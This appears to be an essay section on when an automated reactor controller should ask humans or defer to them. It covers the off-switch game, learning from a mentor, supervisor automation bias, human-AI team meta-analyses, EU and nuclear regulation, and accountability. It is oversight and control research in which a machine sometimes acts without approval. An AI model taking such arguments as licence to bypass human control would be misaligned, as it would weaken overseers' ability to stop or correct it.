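The chemist may also be wrong. The table assumes that she is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the contents react, and that the machine acts on her answer.

| Chance that she is wrong | Expected harm once she answers | Highest runaway risk worth accepting |
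|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 5.0 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 14.7 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 17.9 | None |

A machine that followed the advice of a chemist who is right three times in four would do more harm than one that never called her. About three quarters of the added harm comes from cases where she says water is safe and it isn't. An adviser who says "don't flood it" whenever she is unsure is therefore much more useful than one who guesses.

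The machine usually won't know when the person it is calling will pick up the phone, so each minute it must decide whether to keep waiting. A correct answer saves about 15 units of harm and a runaway adds about 483, so waiting another minute is worthwhile only if an answer in that minute is at least 32 times as likely as a runaway. As the vessel heats up, a runaway becomes more likely, and eventually the machine should inject without an answer.

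What the machine asks for also matters. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a diagnosis that depends on two yes-or-no facts. The machine can work out one from the patient's vital signs, but only a human expert can get the other, by talking to the patient. Together they identify one of four conditions. If all four are equally common, the machine alone is right half the time, and so is an expert who takes over the decision knowing only the second fact. If the machine asks for the missing fact and combines it with its own, it is always right. Similarly, a plant machine that has followed the pressure for an hour may do better to ask the chemist one question than to hand her the controls.

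### The off-switch game

The chemist supplies a fact about the world, but a person may also know better than the machine what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it is unsure how much she would value the plan.

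Suppose a robot's plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 30% chance of being worth −20, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The expected value of going ahead is 1. If the robot waits for her decision and she always chooses correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the expected value is 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever its plan might be either good or bad for her.

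If the person makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh how often she is wrong against how unsure it is about its plan. In this example, waiting for her decision is still better as long as she is wrong less than 46% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, that limit falls to about 9.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

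They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's uncertainty about the plan's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows a plan worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how steeply that chance rises as the plan gets better. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very unsure and her choices closely follow her interests. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

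Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed in their model of human error that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That assumption is doubtful just after a reactor accident begins, which is partly why Britain has its half-hour rule for nuclear plants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of human error and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

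The reactor case also differs from the game in that switching the machine off lets the vessel burst. A plan's value is its advantage over switching the machine off, so if every plan the machine might propose is better than letting the vessel burst, a sensible person would approve them all. The machine would then learn nothing from her approval and would lose time by asking. Asking her is worthwhile only if she can suggest a different option as well as block the machine's.

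The game also has no penalty for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for asking and another for overseeing. In one of its cases, a machine that asks about every plan does worse than one that asks only about doubtful plans, because it incurs the asking penalty more often and the person may block a good plan.

Asking only in some cases can be best even when asking carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code works with. The table shows the value of running the code.

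| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the user does best by allowing the code only on a new computer, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. But when each has private information, giving the human more of it can mean that the machine should defer to her less.

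The machine can often ask people what they want well before an emergency, whereas it can't ask whether the stirrer is working today until today. Suppose it can't tell whether the owners count the harm of venting as 10 or 50, and considers these equally likely. Asking during the emergency would lower its expected harm from 16.94 to about 13.5, so asking is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 0.7% risk of a runaway. The owners could have answered the same question a year earlier at no risk.

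### Learning from a mentor

A machine can also ask questions now so that it needs to ask fewer later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, imagined a machine that makes a long series of decisions, each with some chance of an irreparable disaster. Before any decision, it can ask a mentor what to do. It never observes how risky its choices were, just as an operator who takes a shortcut without having an accident doesn't learn how close she came to one. The researchers compared the machine's chance of getting through the whole series with the mentor's.

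Researchers modelled a machine that can ask a mentor for help, and assumed that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They proved that, in the worst case, the machine still becomes almost certain to cause a disaster as the number of decisions grows if the share it asks about shrinks towards zero. This holds even when the mentor would never cause one.

Suppose a machine faces a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is completely safe and the other has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of disaster. Learning which action is safe in one kind gives no information about the others. If the machine asks only 100 questions, it has to guess in 99% of its decisions and gets about 495,000 of them wrong. Each mistake is very unlikely to cause disaster, but the machine's chance of avoiding disaster altogether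 is only about four in a million. Asking 10,000 questions would solve this problem, but the proof still holds because a harder problem can always be constructed, with more kinds of situation than the machine has questions.

The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a machine could learn in a setting where no disaster is possible. "Vent above a certain pressure" is such a pattern, provided that nobody picks the situations to be as confusing as possible, but a separate, arbitrary answer for every situation is not. Plaut and colleagues give a method for this case.

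1. The machine starts with a set of rules that the mentor might be following and gives each one a weight.
2. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the rules that disagree.
3. For each decision, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and checks which action the rule recommends.
4. If it has never seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

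The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the check for similar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the series of decisions gets longer, the machine's total chance of disaster approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it needs to ask about falls towards zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to machines whose actions permanently change their surroundings and which must avoid disaster and also do their job well. They say the method isn't ready for practical use. It relies on perfectly recognising unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to do, and its guarantee improves very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the guaranteed rate of questions takes about four million times as many decisions. They expect that starting the machine with some data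 would help a lot.

No plant has enough emergencies for a machine to learn on the job by asking a mentor, and the mentor may not answer in time. The machine could ask its questions in a simulator instead, and since the answers would count as training, it could later act without human input. But it would learn to do only about as well as its mentor. A machine trained by the staff at Windscale would have been as unsure as they were about putting water on the burning core. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use such a machine at all if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

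### People as supervisors

A plant's owners might instead let the machine act and have a person watch it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this often works badly. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't automate. The operator must watch a system that hardly ever fails, and even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. The operator's skills also fade because she rarely uses them. When the automation fails, she has to take over in an unusual situation, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

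She also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check them properly in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. People may also rely too much on a machine's output because it is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

Even an attentive supervisor can do harm, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they turned down the emergency cooling. Suppose a machine normally injects the inhibitor but sometimes floods the vessel by mistake. The supervisor catches 80% of its mistakes and makes it inject, but she also overrules 10% of its correct decisions and makes it vent, which causes a harm of 30.

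| Machine floods by mistake | Average harm alone | Average harm with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| 2% of the time | 17.6 | 18.4 |

The same supervisor helps when the machine's error rate is higher, but she does more harm than good once it falls below about 4.6%. Owners who keep improving the machine may therefore also have to train her better or give her less power to overrule it.

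*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using a method registered in advance. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile among the better partner's solo results.

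The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, while creative tasks were more promising, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Combinations of people and AI also tended to do better where people outperformed the AI. This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up from the same research group, includes many more experiments with newer AI. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. These results are a good reason to give an AI assistant to an operator who would otherwise work without one, but they are also a reason to doubt that adding an operator will improve a machine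 that is already better than the operator.

The averages don't predict what would happen at a particular plant. *AutoAnalysis* attributes about 94% of the variation in its second result to differences between the experiments rather than chance. The comparison also somewhat understates how well the combinations do, because it sets them against the better of two measured scores, which is more likely to include some good luck. In practice, owners may not know beforehand whether the person or the machine will do better.

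### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a machine could open a vent at an overheating reactor by itself as long as someone could oversee it. But being able to stop the machine would help little if the plant had no safe state left.

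These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, including safety components in the electricity supply, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A controller at a private chemical plant fits the first group less clearly than one at a power station.

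Nuclear regulators haven't written specific rules for AI that acts alone. In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, but stated that these were neither requirements nor guidance. The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. If both are high, a person may not be able to check the AI's output within a reasonable time. In that case, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage when it doesn't.

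The reactor machine belongs in that category. The regulators think it would be very hard to justify using AI where the consequences of failure are severe enough, and point out that there is no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest using simpler conventional systems to keep the AI's output within safe limits. They also warn that a person supervising the AI may become complacent and stop being an effective backup.

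Not every safety action needs a person's approval, since automatic protection systems have shut down reactors without it for decades. These systems differ from an AI in that engineers can analyse how a fixed threshold will fail. Limiting an AI's output gives some of the same assurance, but only if designers can define a range that is always safe. In a reactor, venting may be terrible in one emergency and necessary in another.

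The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) treats the agency's existing safety standards as limits on how plants may use AI. It describes moving AI from research into operating plants as difficult. It presents its recommendations as expert opinion rather than a consensus of member states.

At an IAEA symposium in Vienna in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy presented a slide forecasting less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that people who work on other safety-critical systems usually emphasise meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety expert, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade, or that people would lose the know-how to respond.

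The slide was about normal operation, but Guerra's second worry also applies to emergencies. Operators learn how a plant behaves partly by running it on ordinary days. If a machine does this routine work and people remain responsible for unusual situations, they will face the hardest decisions with less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

### Keeping someone accountable

Someone might accept that a machine chooses better and still want a person to make the decision. If the machine vents and forty residents fall ill, the residents can reasonably demand that somebody explain why and face the consequences if the decision was careless. A machine can produce an explanation, but it can't resign, pay compensation or go to prison. A person who might be held responsible also has a reason to maintain the plant and question the machine's settings beforehand.

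The weights given to poisoning and explosions partly express a moral judgement, so there is also a democratic argument for having a person set them. People who bear the risk may want that judgement made by someone they can challenge or vote out, even if they agree with every choice the machine makes.

In the table above, supervising the better machine raises the average harm from 17.6 to 18.4, and a town might reasonably accept that increase to have an accountable person in charge. But if waiting for that person's approval adds a 5% risk of a runaway, it adds about 24 units, which more than doubles the expected harm and gives residents a substantially greater chance of being hurt.

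Putting a person in charge also doesn't guarantee that blame will fall on the right person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the crumple zone of a car takes the force of a crash. Three Mile Island was one of her examples. A supervisor with thirty seconds to approve a decision she can't check is in much the same position. Her signature makes her easy to punish, but the people who designed the system and decided to install it may escape scrutiny.

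For fast emergencies, it makes more sense to hold named managers accountable for the results of the machine's decisions. They could approve its weights and limits in advance, which they would have months to consider, and keep a record of the information behind each decision. Residents could object before an accident as well as after one.

The case for having a person decide is stronger when there is time. At Fukushima, hours passed between the order to prepare for venting and the venting itself. In that time, a person could ask whether everyone had left the town, hear from its officials and take responsibility for the decision. Meanwhile, a machine could prepare the valves, then carry out her decision.
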